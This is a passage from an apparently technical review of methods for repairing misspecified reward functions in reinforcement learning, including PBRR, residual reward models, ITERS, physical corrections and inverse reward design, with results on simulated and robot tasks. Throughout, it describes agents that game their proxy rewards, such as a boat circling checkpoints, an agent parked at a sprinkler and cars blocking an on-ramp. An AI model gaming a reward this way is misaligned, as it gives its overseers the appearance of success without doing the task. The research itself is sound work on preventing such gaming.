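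Now let g be −1.2 on each of the five repeat passes. The circling boat's return falls from 10 to 4, the difference becomes 6 − 4 = 2, and the probability rises to 0.88. But adding 1 point to each of the finishing boat's six passes would do equally well if g could leave the other boat alone. The returns would then be 12 and 10, again a difference of 2. The preference loss can't tell these corrections apart, and L⁻ can. With λ₂ = 1, the possibilities compare as follows:

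| Correction | Finishing return | Circling return | Preference loss | L⁻ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 | 4.02 | 0 | 4.02 |
| Lower circling by 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Raise finishing by 6 | 12 | 10 | 0.13 | 36 | 36.13 |
| Lower by 3 and raise by 3 | 9 | 7 | 0.13 | 9 | 9.13 |

The penalty also helps apply the correction to the right steps. Both boats make a first pass through the first five checkpoints, so lowering the reward for first passes would lower both returns equally. That wouldn't improve the prediction, and L⁻ would penalize the change to the finishing boat's rewards. Only the rewards for repeat passes can change without a penalty. Distinguishing repeat passes from first passes again requires a state that records which checkpoints the boat has passed.

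Raising the preferred run's reward is risky because that run often comes from the reference policy, which may be mediocre. If the reference boat takes a slow route along the bank, higher rewards for its steps will lead the trained boat to take the same route. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw this happen in a small grid world where an agent has to water tomatoes. Their reference policy visited only three tomatoes. When they fitted the correction with the preference loss alone, the steps towards those three became so valuable that the agent also went there and left the others unexplored.

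Lowering the rejected run's reward is the right choice if the proxy is "overly optimistic", meaning that it never gives any step less than the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most known cases of reward hacking roughly fit this description, because designers underestimate how small rewards add up or overlook a bug that gets rewarded. L⁺ also assumes that a correctly ranked pair has correct rewards, which can easily be false. Suppose that one reference boat drifts and scores nothing. The person prefers circling to drifting, and the proxy ranks the two runs the same way, so L⁺ penalises any correction to the circling run, including the one it needs.

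For this reason, both penalty weights equal 10 divided by the number of correctly ranked pairs collected so far. As those pairs accumulate, the penalties shrink and the labels count for more.

### Results on four tasks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four simulated tasks from an existing collection of reward-hacking problems. They rearranged the tomatoes in one task to make it harder.

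| Task | Fault in the proxy | What the agent learns from it | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting lockdown rules in a pandemic | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict rules when few people are infected | Imitates real governments' strategies |
| Giving insulin to a diabetes patient | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller |
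| Steering self-driving cars that are joining a highway | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Blocks the on-ramp so that highway traffic stays fast | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | Pays for standing at a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered | Goes to the sprinkler and stays there | Waters only some of the tomatoes |

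They compared it with five alternatives. One trained on the unrepaired proxy while staying close to the reference policy, and used no labels. Two learned the whole reward from preferences, and two learned a correction term with the ordinary preference loss. In each pair, one method also kept the policy close to the reference. They also trained agents on the true reward as a best-case comparison.

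After two rounds of labels, PBRR's policies did much better than those of every alternative on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, the highway task, learning the whole reward from scratch did equally well. By the end of training, PBRR matched or beat every alternative and beat the reference policy on all four tasks. The other methods' performance often rose and fell as more labels came in, and nobody could tell which round to stop at without access to the true reward.

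The tomato task shows what a designer's rough reward can contribute. After 1,800 labels, the method that started from scratch had learned to reward the agent every time it entered a square with a tomato, because the labels favoured runs with more such visits. The agent therefore stayed at one tomato. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato, and so does the proxy, apart from its mistake about the sprinkler. Repairing the proxy preserves this rule, which a method starting from scratch has to learn from comparisons.

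In further experiments, PBRR became less stable and reached lower returns on every task when it used the preference loss alone, without the penalties L⁺ and L⁻. Removing only L⁺ hurt most in the pandemic task, and removing only L⁻ hurt most in the insulin task. On the other two tasks, either penalty was enough. When half of the comparisons were between two runs of the trained policy, learning was generally slower or less stable, although this version eventually did better than the original in the pandemic task.

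The method still worked with some poor inputs. Results were largely unchanged when the reference policy was untrained and random, which suggests that the reference matters mainly for showing states that the trained policy avoids. The method also worked with proxies that gave too little reward for good behaviour, although it then needed more labels in the tomato task. It failed in that task when the proxy was a random network. Repair requires a proxy that contains some information about the task, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend learning a reward function from scratch when the proxy contains none.

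A scripted teacher, rather than a person, provided all of these labels, choosing between runs using the true reward and the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Each round also took many labels, with 361 in the highway and tomato tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task, so the early advantage in the pandemic task depended on more than 12,000 labels. The number of runs was far smaller, since 79 runs of each policy are enough to produce 6,241 pairs, but a person would still have to judge each pair or find a quicker way to rank the runs.

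In the tomato task, the researchers also tested less reliable teachers. Making the teacher slightly more random did not affect performance. Performance fell when they halved the influence of differences in return on the teacher's choices, so that a pair it had labeled correctly 90% of the time was labeled correctly only 75% of the time.

The main results average only three training runs per method, each with a different random seed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added six runs per method, but these covered fewer rounds on all tasks except the tomato task. Across all nine runs, PBRR was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round on every task except the highway task. No alternative was significantly better than PBRR after the first labels.

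A repaired reward can also fail when a policy trains on it for too long. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies, from different random seeds, on the final rewards for the pandemic, insulin and highway tasks. These policies came close to the best achievable return. When training continued for much longer than it had during the repair, the pandemic policy improved and the highway policy did no worse, but the insulin policy eventually deteriorated. Presumably the longer training led to behaviour that had never appeared in a labelled run, where neither the proxy nor the correction was reliable. The researchers advise training on a repaired reward for about as long as the policies trained during its repair.

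### What the guarantees cover

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove two kinds of guarantee. The first concerns cumulative regret, the total return lost during learning compared with always acting optimally. Over T rounds, this regret grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the average loss per round shrinks roughly as 1/√T. Up to constant factors, this bound matches an earlier one for learning from preferences without a proxy.

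The proof assumes that a run's return is a weighted sum of known features, that the weights and features have known limits, and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. It also applies only to a modified version of the algorithm, which keeps track of which policies could still be the best. This version compares the trained policy with the reference only while both could be the best and the comparison is informative enough. Otherwise it switches to the pair of policies whose comparison would reduce its uncertainty most. Finding that pair is infeasible in the four tasks, so the version that produced the results above always uses the reference policy, and the regret bound doesn't apply to it. When the researchers ran the analysed version on three random problems with six states each, regret grew more slowly than √T. However, they had to use a much narrower margin of uncertainty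 than the theorem specifies, because with the theorem's margin the algorithm never ruled out any policy.

The second guarantee does concern the simpler version. If the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds, then its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. The argument goes as follows:

1. The trained policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so by that reward none of its runs falls short of optimal behaviour.
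2. By the repaired reward, then, each of its runs is at least as good as each run of the reference policy.
3. The policy hasn't changed since the last round, so the labels already cover all of these pairs, and the repaired reward ranks every labelled pair as the person did.
4. By the true reward, too, each run of the trained policy is therefore at least as good as each reference run.

This conclusion requires labels without mistakes on every pair of runs that the two policies can produce. The person must judge runs by how far they fall short of optimal behaviour, the correction must fit all the labels, and the penalties must shrink to zero. In the experiments, the scripted teacher compared returns instead of these shortfalls, and sometimes chose the worse run. The conclusion also doesn't guarantee that the policy will stop changing, and being no worse than the reference means little if the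 reference is random.

The simpler version can get stuck on a policy that is better than the reference but worse than the best one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct a problem with a single choice among four options. The proxy ranks a bad option first, and one comparison with the reference is enough to demote it. The agent then moves to the option the proxy ranked second, which is better than the reference. From then on the person's labels match the proxy's ranking, so the loss discourages any further change, and the agent never tries the best option. Similarly, a boat trained on a repaired reward could finish the race by a roundabout route, beat a clumsy reference boat every time, and never improve.

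In a companion example, the option the proxy ranks second is the best one, and one comparison fully repairs the reward. Comparing random pairs from n options would take n/2 comparisons on average. The number of comparisons PBRR saves therefore depends on how good the proxy is once its worst mistake is corrected.

### Residual Reward Models

A few months earlier, in July 2025, another group had published a method with the same additive form, and it has since revised the paper. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, wanted to reduce the number of labels that robots need. They call the existing reward a prior and the correction a residual, and they tried three kinds of prior:

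- **Hand-written rewards.** For most arm tasks, the prior penalised the distance from the robot's hand to the object and from the object to its target. For walking, it penalised a torso that wasn't upright.
- **Rewards written by a language model.** GPT-5 received a description of the task and the simulator's code and wrote a reward function. The researchers sampled five versions and kept the one that ran best.
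- **Rewards learned from demonstrations.** An algorithm inferred a reward from expert runs, 50 of them for tasks in which the robot received positions instead of images.

The residual is unusual in that it takes the prior's value as an input, alongside the state and action, and its output on each step must lie between −1 and 1. The extra input lets it learn a rule such as "the higher the prior, the more to subtract". In theory, the method looks for the reward that best explains the labels while staying near the prior, which would mean penalising the square of the residual. Cao and colleagues replaced that penalty with the hard limit on the output. In the small race, the network couldn't subtract 1.2 on one step, but it could spread the same 6 points over more of the circling boat's steps. Priors that vary a lot from step to step would outweigh such a small correction, so the researchers scale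 them down.

Keeping the prior separate also avoids a problem with training one network on demonstrations and then on preferences. On a task where a robot arm presses a button, that approach stalled at 20% success, while the residual method reached 100% with the same demonstrations. When the researchers switched from the demonstration loss to the preference loss, the training signal fell almost to zero and the reward stopped changing.

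The main tests compared the residual method with PEBBLE, an established method that learns the whole reward from preferences between clips. They covered four arm tasks, two walking tasks and image-based versions of two of the arm tasks, with ten training runs each and labels from a scripted teacher. The residual method learned faster than PEBBLE with all three kinds of prior. In a separate test on two arm tasks, agents trained only on a prior succeeded at most 60% of the time, and adding the residual raised success to 100%. In the image-based tasks, agents trained only on either of the two priors tested alone almost never succeeded, because those priors could refer only to the object's starting position.

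Rewards written by GPT-5 worked best on the arm tasks when the robot received positions, but were slower than the hand-written prior for walking. The reason is in the code for the two-legged walker, which added up points for speed, upright posture and height, with posture and height making up half of the maximum. A robot could collect that half by standing still, so the residual first had to cancel part of the prior. The simulator's own reward multiplies posture by speed, which makes standing still worth much less.

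The arm tasks normally used 50 labels every 5,000 steps, or 5,000 labels over a full run. Cao and colleagues then cut each batch to as few as 5 labels, or asked for a batch only every 20,000 steps. PEBBLE's success rate dropped below 60% at both extremes. With hand-written or GPT-5 priors, the residual method stayed at 85% or higher, even with the smallest batches, which total only 500 labels. The prior learned from demonstrations did worse with small batches because it gave little guidance outside the situations the demonstrations covered. Cao and colleagues also tested the method with wrong labels.

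The most surprising result came from reversing the sign of the hand-written prior, so that it rewarded the arm for staying away from the button. An agent trained on this reward alone learned nothing useful, but one trained with the residual added still reached 100% success. The residual takes the prior's value as an input, so it can learn that lower values go with preferred behaviour and correct for the reversed sign. The distances were also small enough for a residual of at most 1 to outweigh them. However, on a task in which the arm unlocks a door, the agent with the reversed prior learned more slowly than PEBBLE, which had no prior.

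To test the policies outside simulation, the researchers ran them on a real Franka Panda arm without further training. Each result is an average over 100 attempts, 20 for each of five training runs.

| Task | Training steps in simulation | PEBBLE | Residual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a cube | 150,000 | 95% | 100% |
| Push a cube to a target | 600,000 | 50% | 70% |
| Push a cube to a target | 800,000 | 90% | 95% |
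| Pick up a cube and carry it to a target | 600,000 | 0% | 85% |
| Pick up a cube and carry it to a target | 800,000 | 0% | 95% |

In the pushing task, the prior mostly sped up training, since PEBBLE nearly caught up. PEBBLE never learned to pick up the cube within the training shown, but adding a prior that only rewarded moving the hand towards the cube led to success. The robot results show that the behaviour transfers to a real arm, but not that people could have taught it, because the labels for these policies came from the simulator's true reward.

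In a separate experiment, five human volunteers gave 400 labels, 20 at a time over the first 200,000 steps, for a task in which a simulated arm opens a window. The residual method learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE. But the volunteers could see each clip's cumulative reward above it, calculated from the true reward that the method was supposed to learn from their choices, so anyone unsure which clip was better could pick the one with the higher number.

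Cao and colleagues describe the true reward total shown with each clip as a reference for doubtful cases. In one example they give, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy, so the volunteers weren't simply copying the number. Still, seeing the totals probably made their labels more consistent with the true reward than unaided judgements would have been, especially for close pairs. In a real repair, nobody could show these totals, because anyone who could calculate them wouldn't need labels.

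### Why the residual method struggles with reward hacking

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the residual method as one alternative to PBRR, and it did poorly on the problems where PBRR did well. In the tomato task, they found that the agent first learned to walk to the sprinkler, as the proxy encouraged. All its runs took roughly the same route past three tomatoes, and the teacher preferred the runs that visited more of them. The correction therefore raised the reward along that route, which gave the agent even more reason to take it, and the next round produced more of the same comparisons. The agent never went to the tomatoes in the upper half of the grid, so the labels provided no information about them.

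The reward at the sprinkler also went uncorrected. If both runs in a pair end at the sprinkler, its reward appears in both returns and largely cancels. Only a comparison with a run that stays away from the sprinkler can reveal that the reward there is too high. PBRR gets such runs from the reference policy.

In Cao and colleagues' arm tasks, the prior is incomplete but points in a useful direction. An agent that moves its hand towards a button will sometimes touch it and sometimes push it partway, so the residual can learn what is missing from choices between those attempts. The reversed prior can also be corrected, even though it drives the arm away from the button, because it is wrong in the same way everywhere and a rule learned in any part of the workspace applies to the rest. The tomato proxy, in contrast, is wrong at a single location, and the agent learns nothing on the way there that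 reveals the mistake.

In their comparison, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the one in the original robot experiments, and labels on much longer stretches of behaviour than the original 50-step clips. Either change might have put the residual method at a disadvantage. When they gave the residual method PBRR's three-part loss, it still needed more labels than PBRR in every task except the highway one. This supports their view that the choice of runs to compare is a large part of the problem.

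A designer can get some idea of which situation applies by training an agent on the proxy reward and watching it. If the agent makes partial progress on the task, comparisons among its own runs may be enough. If it immediately exploits the proxy, the person comparing runs also needs to see some from a policy that behaves differently.

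## What other feedback on a trajectory can correct a reward?

When a person prefers the racing boat to the circling one, the label records only which run was better. The person usually knows more, such as when the circling run went wrong, what was wrong with it and what the boat should have done instead. A reward model has to infer this from many labels. Other kinds of feedback record some of it directly, but interpreting each kind requires an assumption about what the person meant.

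### Marking the bad stretch

In an early method called ITERS, the user marks the part of a trajectory that is at fault. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, start from a proxy reward and repeat these steps:

1. Train the agent for 10,000 or 20,000 steps, depending on the task.
2. Show the user the ten runs that score highest on the current reward.
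3. Let the user mark the start and end of any bad stretch and explain what was wrong with it.
4. For each marked stretch, generate 10,000 artificial ones with the same fault, and train a neural network to predict how often the user has marked such behaviour.
5. Subtract the predicted number of marks, multiplied by a weight λ, from the proxy reward, and return to step 1.

Showing the user the highest-scoring runs makes them likely to see any exploit the agent has found. If the user marks the same fault in several rounds, the penalty for it grows. The penalty isn't potential-based, despite the word "shaping" in the title, so it can change which policy is best.

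The explanation can name a feature of the state, an action or a rule. The system then makes artificial copies of the stretch, keeping what the user named and randomising the rest. If the user marks a lap of the circling boat and gives the repeat passes as the reason, every artificial lap would contain repeat passes, but the boat would be on fire in only some of them. A single explained mark can therefore show whether the user objected to the fire or the repeat passes, which would otherwise take further comparisons.

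Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS on three simulated tasks:

| Task | What the proxy leaves out | What the simulated user marks | Best λ | Average number of marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal in a 5×5 grid | A cost for turning, so the agent spins on the spot | Four turns in a row | 0.1 | 3 |
| Drive on a four-lane highway | A cost for changing lanes | More than two lane changes in five steps | 2 | 123 |
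| Keep a shop in stock | The cost of deliveries | More than five orders in seven days | 0.5 | 4 |

With the best λ, the agents in the grid and stock tasks did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The highway agent changed lanes about as rarely as one trained on the true reward, but it needed far more marks because a car can weave through traffic in many ways, while there is only one way to turn four times in a row.

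The right weight varied a lot between tasks. On the highway, weights of 0.5 and 1 failed to reduce the lane changes within 50 rounds. In the grid, a weight of 0.2 worked more slowly than 0.1, perhaps because the stronger penalty also discouraged good actions. The researchers found the right weights by trial and error. In a real repair, the user would have to choose the weight λ by watching the agent's behaviour.

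The users in these tests were programs that followed a fixed rule and always gave the right explanation. A real user might overlook a stretch of a trajectory or give the wrong reason, and the system would then generate 10,000 misleading examples. In the stock task, the explanation was the missing rule itself, so anyone who could give it could have written most of the penalty by hand, leaving only its size to learn. Gajcin and colleagues planned a later study with real users.

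### Pushing the robot

Someone who pushes a robot arm onto a different path shows it a better way to behave, whereas a mark only identifies bad behaviour. Robots traditionally treated a push as a disturbance, giving way to it and then returning to their original path. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017) argued that people push a robot because its objective is wrong, so the robot should learn from the push.

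In their example, a robot carries a mug too high above a table and a person pushes its arm down. The robot's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the mug's height. While the person pushes, the robot repeatedly does the following:

1. It estimates the path the person intends by bending its planned path in the direction of the push and spreading the change smoothly along the path.
2. It adds up each feature along both paths.
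3. It changes the weights by the difference:

   new weights = old weights + α × [Φ(intended path) − Φ(planned path)]

4. It plans a new path with the new weights.

Here Φ is the list of feature totals and α is the step size. The intended path has less total height than the planned one, so the weight on height falls and the robot keeps the mug low after the person lets go.

This treats the push as a comparison between the path the robot had planned and the corrected path. For a reward of this form, a Bradley-Terry label preferring the corrected path would move the weights in the same direction. Only the step size would differ, because the Bradley-Terry step shrinks as the model assigns a higher probability to the person's choice.

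Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people, all with technical backgrounds. The robot carried a cup and tilted it, lifted it too high or moved it over a laptop. When the robot learned from pushes, people pushed more gently and for less time than when it only gave way, and its path was closer to the desired one. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of the task at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the robot that didn't learn. But they didn't find the learning robot any more predictable.

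The experiment was easier than most real corrections would be. Participants saw the desired path in advance, and the robot considered only two features, its speed and the one that needed correcting. With more features, a push can teach the robot things the person didn't intend. Dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to reduce this unintended learning. One remedy is to update only the feature that the push changed most, but that change may be a side effect.

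*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) interprets several corrections together. For example, a person might push the arm away from the laptop, accidentally raising the cup, and then push it back down. If the robot considers only the first push, it may conclude that the person wants the cup higher.

### Changing the scene

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, October 2026) proposed that people could edit the scene instead of correcting the robot's motion. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. Since the robot's path, speed and posture stay the same, only the moved objects can explain the correction.

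FERRET learns a feature, such as closeness to a laptop, from recordings that start with a bad situation and end with an acceptable one. It trains a network with a Bradley-Terry loss to give lower values to later steps in each recording. The recordings can show either a robot arm or an object moving.

In one test, a cup stood next to the laptop, but the feature depended only on the laptop. No network learned this from recordings of the arm moving away from the laptop, because the arm was also moving away from the cup. When the laptop moved instead of the arm, a network that received the robot hand's position relative to each object learned roughly the right feature. Two networks that had to infer these relative positions marked too wide an area as bad, and an earlier method failed to connect the feature with the laptop.

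The researchers made all the recordings themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how other people would use the method. Editing the scene also can't correct a robot that moves too fast, because its speed is the same before and after the edit.

### When people take over

People also give feedback by not intervening. If someone watches a robot for eight seconds before taking the controls, its behaviour was probably acceptable at first and then got worse. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (November 2026), Wang and Fitzgerald used this idea to extract two sets of preferences from 876 corrections made by 120 people supervising a robot arm that picked up and placed objects.

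The first set compares the person's correction with the motion the robot had planned, point by point. The second covers the time before the takeover and assumes each moment was better than the next. The first was particularly useful for inferring where the person wanted the object to go, and the second for predicting when they would take over. A model that combined them did well on both tests, even with people whose corrections it had not trained on. Assuming a steady decline was more accurate than assuming that the behaviour improved to a peak before getting worse.

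Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned values to control a robot. The training also used the correct destination for each object, so the preferences alone didn't produce these results. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) found that timing helps mainly early in a correction. Once the robot's gripper has released the object, its position already reveals almost everything about the goal.

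A takeover may improve on the robot's plan without being a good way to do the task. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed real corrections and found that people tend to step in when the robot stops making progress, and that their corrections are often suboptimal. Its method therefore relies less on corrections as they become rarer and returns to the original task reward.

*When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot et al., 2026) used human corrections only to learn when a robot needed adjusting and in which directions. The task reward determined the adjustment itself. Across three tasks that required precise movements, the success rate rose from 33% to 75%, with 36 attempts before and 36 after. A policy that copied the human corrections succeeded 31% of the time, but it could also adjust the robot in more directions, which may have contributed to the difference. This method and Q-OIL both depend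 on a sound task reward, so neither can correct a wrong one.

Late takeovers are also a problem because they include the movements needed to recover from a mistake. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, gave operators a headset that displayed the robot's planned motion, so they could take over before anything went wrong. The researchers paired each rejected plan with the movement that replaced it, and used these preference pairs to train the policy without a reward model.

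With the same training method, early takeovers led to success rates 8 to 32 percentage points higher than late ones across all four tasks. But when the researchers combined two episodes of early corrections with three of late ones, success fell to between 0% and 20%, lower than with either kind alone. Imitating the corrections in this mixture worked better than imitating either kind alone, so combining the preference pairs seems to be the problem. Each success rate comes from only 25 attempts.

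### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer who writes a proxy reward has also given feedback, because the choice of that function over others is evidence of what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, point out that designers choose a reward with particular environments in mind. The reward may be a good guide to behaviour there and a poor one elsewhere. Their method assumes that

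P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true return of the behaviour the proxy produces in the training environment)

where ∝ means "proportional to" and the training environment is the one the designer had in mind. The number β expresses how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the proxy that the designer wrote.

Suppose the designer of the boat race had in mind a river too narrow to turn round in. On that river, a reward that gives a point for every pass of a checkpoint produces the same scores as one that counts only the first pass. If the two rewards seemed equally likely to be the intended one beforehand, they remain equally likely after the designer chooses the first. On a wider river, circling earns 30 points under the first reward and 3 under the second, while racing earns 10 under both. An agent that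 maximises its worst-case score across the two rewards will therefore race, and no one has to watch it circle to correct it.

The same reasoning goes wrong if the designer had the wide river in mind and didn't foresee the circling. The method assumes that the proxy leads to good behaviour in the training environment, so it would treat circling as evidence of what the designer wants.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps where lava appeared only after the designer had chosen the reward. Their agent entered the lava less often than one that optimized the proxy reward as written, even when it had no direct way to identify lava. Both agents did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier that had not been trained on lava and could misclassify it as the goal.

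Planning for the worst case also makes the agent avoid unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a pot of gold. The method can't infer the true reward if it is outside the set considered, and it has to solve a planning problem for many candidate rewards. The experiments used proxy rewards that the researchers picked or drew at random, so they didn't test how real designers choose rewards.

Asking the designer more questions can reduce the remaining uncertainty. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the designer choose between reward functions. Gajcin and colleagues object that this requires the designer to understand how each part of a reward affects the agent, which is hard even for people trained in reinforcement learning.

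### One formula for many kinds of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe many kinds of feedback, including comparisons, pushes and written rewards, as choices between trajectories, even when the person never sees a list of options. The probability of a choice c is

P(c) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ the person had. The function ψ turns an option into a trajectory, and r is the return of that trajectory under a candidate reward. A larger β means the person chooses the best option more reliably, and β = 0 means they choose at random. With two trajectories and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

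To apply the formula, the designer has to specify the options and the trajectory each one stands for. When a person can press an emergency stop, pressing it stands for a trajectory in which the robot stays where it is, and doing nothing stands for the trajectory the robot had planned. When a person approves or disapproves of the robot's behaviour, approval stands for what the robot did, and disapproval for what the person expected it to do. In inverse reward design, the options are the reward functions the designer could have written, and each stands for the behaviour it produces in the training environment.

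The example of the robot with the mug shows how this works for a comparison and a correction. Suppose two rewards are equally likely. One subtracts a point for every 10 cm of the mug's average height, and the other ignores height. Let β be 1.

**Comparison.** The person sees two paths, with average heights of 50 cm and 30 cm, and chooses the lower one. The first reward gives the paths returns of −5 and −3, so the probability of this choice is 0.88. Under the second reward, it is 0.5. The probability that the person cares about height rises from 0.5 to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.5) = 0.64.

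**Correction.** The robot plans the 50 cm path and the person pushes it down to 30 cm. Suppose the person could have produced paths at 30, 40, 50 or 60 cm. Under the first reward, the probability of choosing 30 cm is

exp(−3) / [exp(−3) + exp(−4) + exp(−5) + exp(−6)] = 0.64

Under the second reward, it is 0.25, so the probability that the person cares about height rises to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.25) = 0.72. The correction is stronger evidence than the comparison because the person rejected three alternatives instead of one.

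The result depends heavily on which options the designer includes. If the list also contains 10 cm and 20 cm, the probability that the person cares about height falls to 0.34. Under the formula, the push is then evidence against caring about height, since someone who cared would be expected to push further. But the person may have stopped early because the arm was heavy and they got tired. Bajcsy and colleagues allow for this by including a penalty for the person's effort in their model.

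If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, an algorithm can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. Jeon and colleagues illustrated this with a robot arm that had to move efficiently while staying a suitable distance from a person and a table. They began with 1,371 candidate rewards and used a known true reward to generate the feedback. A proxy reward that worked in two training environments ruled out many candidates, but some of the rest caused bad behaviour in two other environments. After one improved trajectory and one comparison, every remaining candidate produced the right behaviour in all four environments.

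The type of feedback a person chooses can also be informative. Someone who stops a robot when they could have corrected it may think that no small correction would be enough. But Jeon and colleagues warn that if the model of the person is wrong, the robot may learn a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

### Choosing between kinds of feedback

The kinds of feedback differ in what they require from the person as well as in what they reveal:

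| Feedback | What it reveals | What the person must do | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Which of two runs is better | Watch both runs | The runs differ in several ways |
| Marked stretch | Where a run went wrong and, with an explanation, why | Find the stretch and identify the fault | The explanation is wrong |
| Push or takeover | A better alternative from the same position | Supervise the robot and be able to control it | The correction has side effects or includes recovery from a mistake |
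| Scene edit | Which object matters | Move objects while the robot repeats its motion | The fault is in the motion itself |
| Emergency stop | That stopping is better than continuing | React in time | The person stops the robot for an unrelated reason |
| Written reward | What behaviour the designer wants in familiar environments | Write a reward and check its effects | The designer overlooked an exploit |

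*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how far different kinds of feedback narrow down the possible rewards. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations of the whole task narrowed them most, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited feedback, the order was comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and stops. A comparison can rank any two trajectories, whereas a correction covers only trajectories with the same starting point, and a stop concerns only the rest of a single trajectory. The analysis assumes that the teacher makes no mistakes and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

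The order can also depend on which trajectories the person judges. In one set of tests, an agent had to cross a grid without touching lava. When the researchers selected the feedback at random, emergency stops taught the agent more than comparisons did. Most of the stops came just before the agent entered lava, while two randomly chosen trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it.

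## How many judgements are needed, and about which trajectories?

When a person chooses between two clips, the answer carries at most one bit of information. It carries the full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. If one clip has a probability p of winning, the answer carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.84 bits at p = 0.73 and only 0.08 bits at p = 0.99. Part of this concerns the person's slips and not the reward, so a label reveals even less about the reward itself.

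In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimated that each person's comparisons provide a few hundred bits of information an hour. At their assumed pace of 750 labels an hour, one person would need about nine hours to provide 6,800 labels, their largest budget. If each label carried a full bit, the total would be 850 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph of text.

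A learner needs few labels to choose from a small set of candidate rewards. Singling out one of N candidates takes at least log₂ N two-way answers. For the 1,371 candidates in Jeon and colleagues' robot-arm example, that is 11 comparisons if each one rules out half of the remaining candidates and the person never errs. A neural network, however, has many thousands of parameters, and 850 bytes of answers can't determine them. Most of the information a reward model needs must therefore come from other sources, such as demonstrations, unlabelled behaviour, or a reward function that someone has already written.

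In practice, many labels provide less than the maximum information. In the Atari games Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so rare that many pairs of clips contain none, so the scripted teacher can only label those pairs as ties.

### Adding demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues supplemented the labels with demonstrations. An expert game tester played three to nine episodes of each of nine Atari games, which comes to between 12 and 84 minutes of play per game. Training then went as follows:

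1. The agent learned to imitate the demonstrations.
2. An annotator labelled up to 500 pairs of clips from the imitating agent's play.
3. The reward model trained on these labels, and the agent trained on the reward model while keeping the demonstrations in its memory.
4. After every 100,000 steps, the annotator labelled more pairs and the reward model trained again.

The full schedule spread 6,800 labels over 50 million steps. The labelling rate fell to half its initial value after 5 million steps and to one eleventh by the end. Three reduced schedules used 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels.

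Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. The gain was largest in games where an agent exploring alone rarely finds anything worth judging. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that learned only from preferences made no progress, however many labels they received. In Qbert, about 1,100 labels with demonstrations gave better results than 6,800 without. A fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement.

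Demonstrations also supplied labels that needed no human judgement. In some experiments, the researchers paired each clip of the agent's early play with a random clip of the expert's play and automatically marked the expert's as better. This added up to 1,000 labels and helped in the three games that are hardest to explore. It hurt in Breakout, where the expert had not discovered the best strategy. In Enduro, the demonstrations themselves hurt performance because the expert played worse than the trained agents.

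More labels did not always help. In BeamRider without demonstrations, performance peaked with a small number of labels and then fell as more were added. Most of these results come from a scripted teacher, with three runs per condition. The contractors' labels led to better performance than the scripted ones only in BeamRider, and to clearly worse performance in three other games, so training with human labels would probably take more labels than the scripted results suggest.

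### A bound for simple rewards

Experiments show how many labels were enough for a particular task, while a theorem can show how the number needed grows as the task gets harder. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) gives one of the first such theorems for comparisons of whole trajectories.

They describe each trajectory τ by a list of d numbers, φ(τ), and assume that its true return is a weighted sum of them, s(τ) = w · φ(τ). For the boat race, the list might contain the number of first passes, the number of repeat passes and the number of steps, so d would be 3. In each round, the learner runs two policies once each and receives one preference label. Its cumulative regret after T rounds is

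regret = Σ [s(π*) − ½(s(π₁) + s(π₂))]

where π* is the best policy, π₁ and π₂ are the two policies run in that round, and s(π) is a policy's average return. The theorem states that, with high probability and apart from logarithmic factors,

regret ≤ C × d × √T

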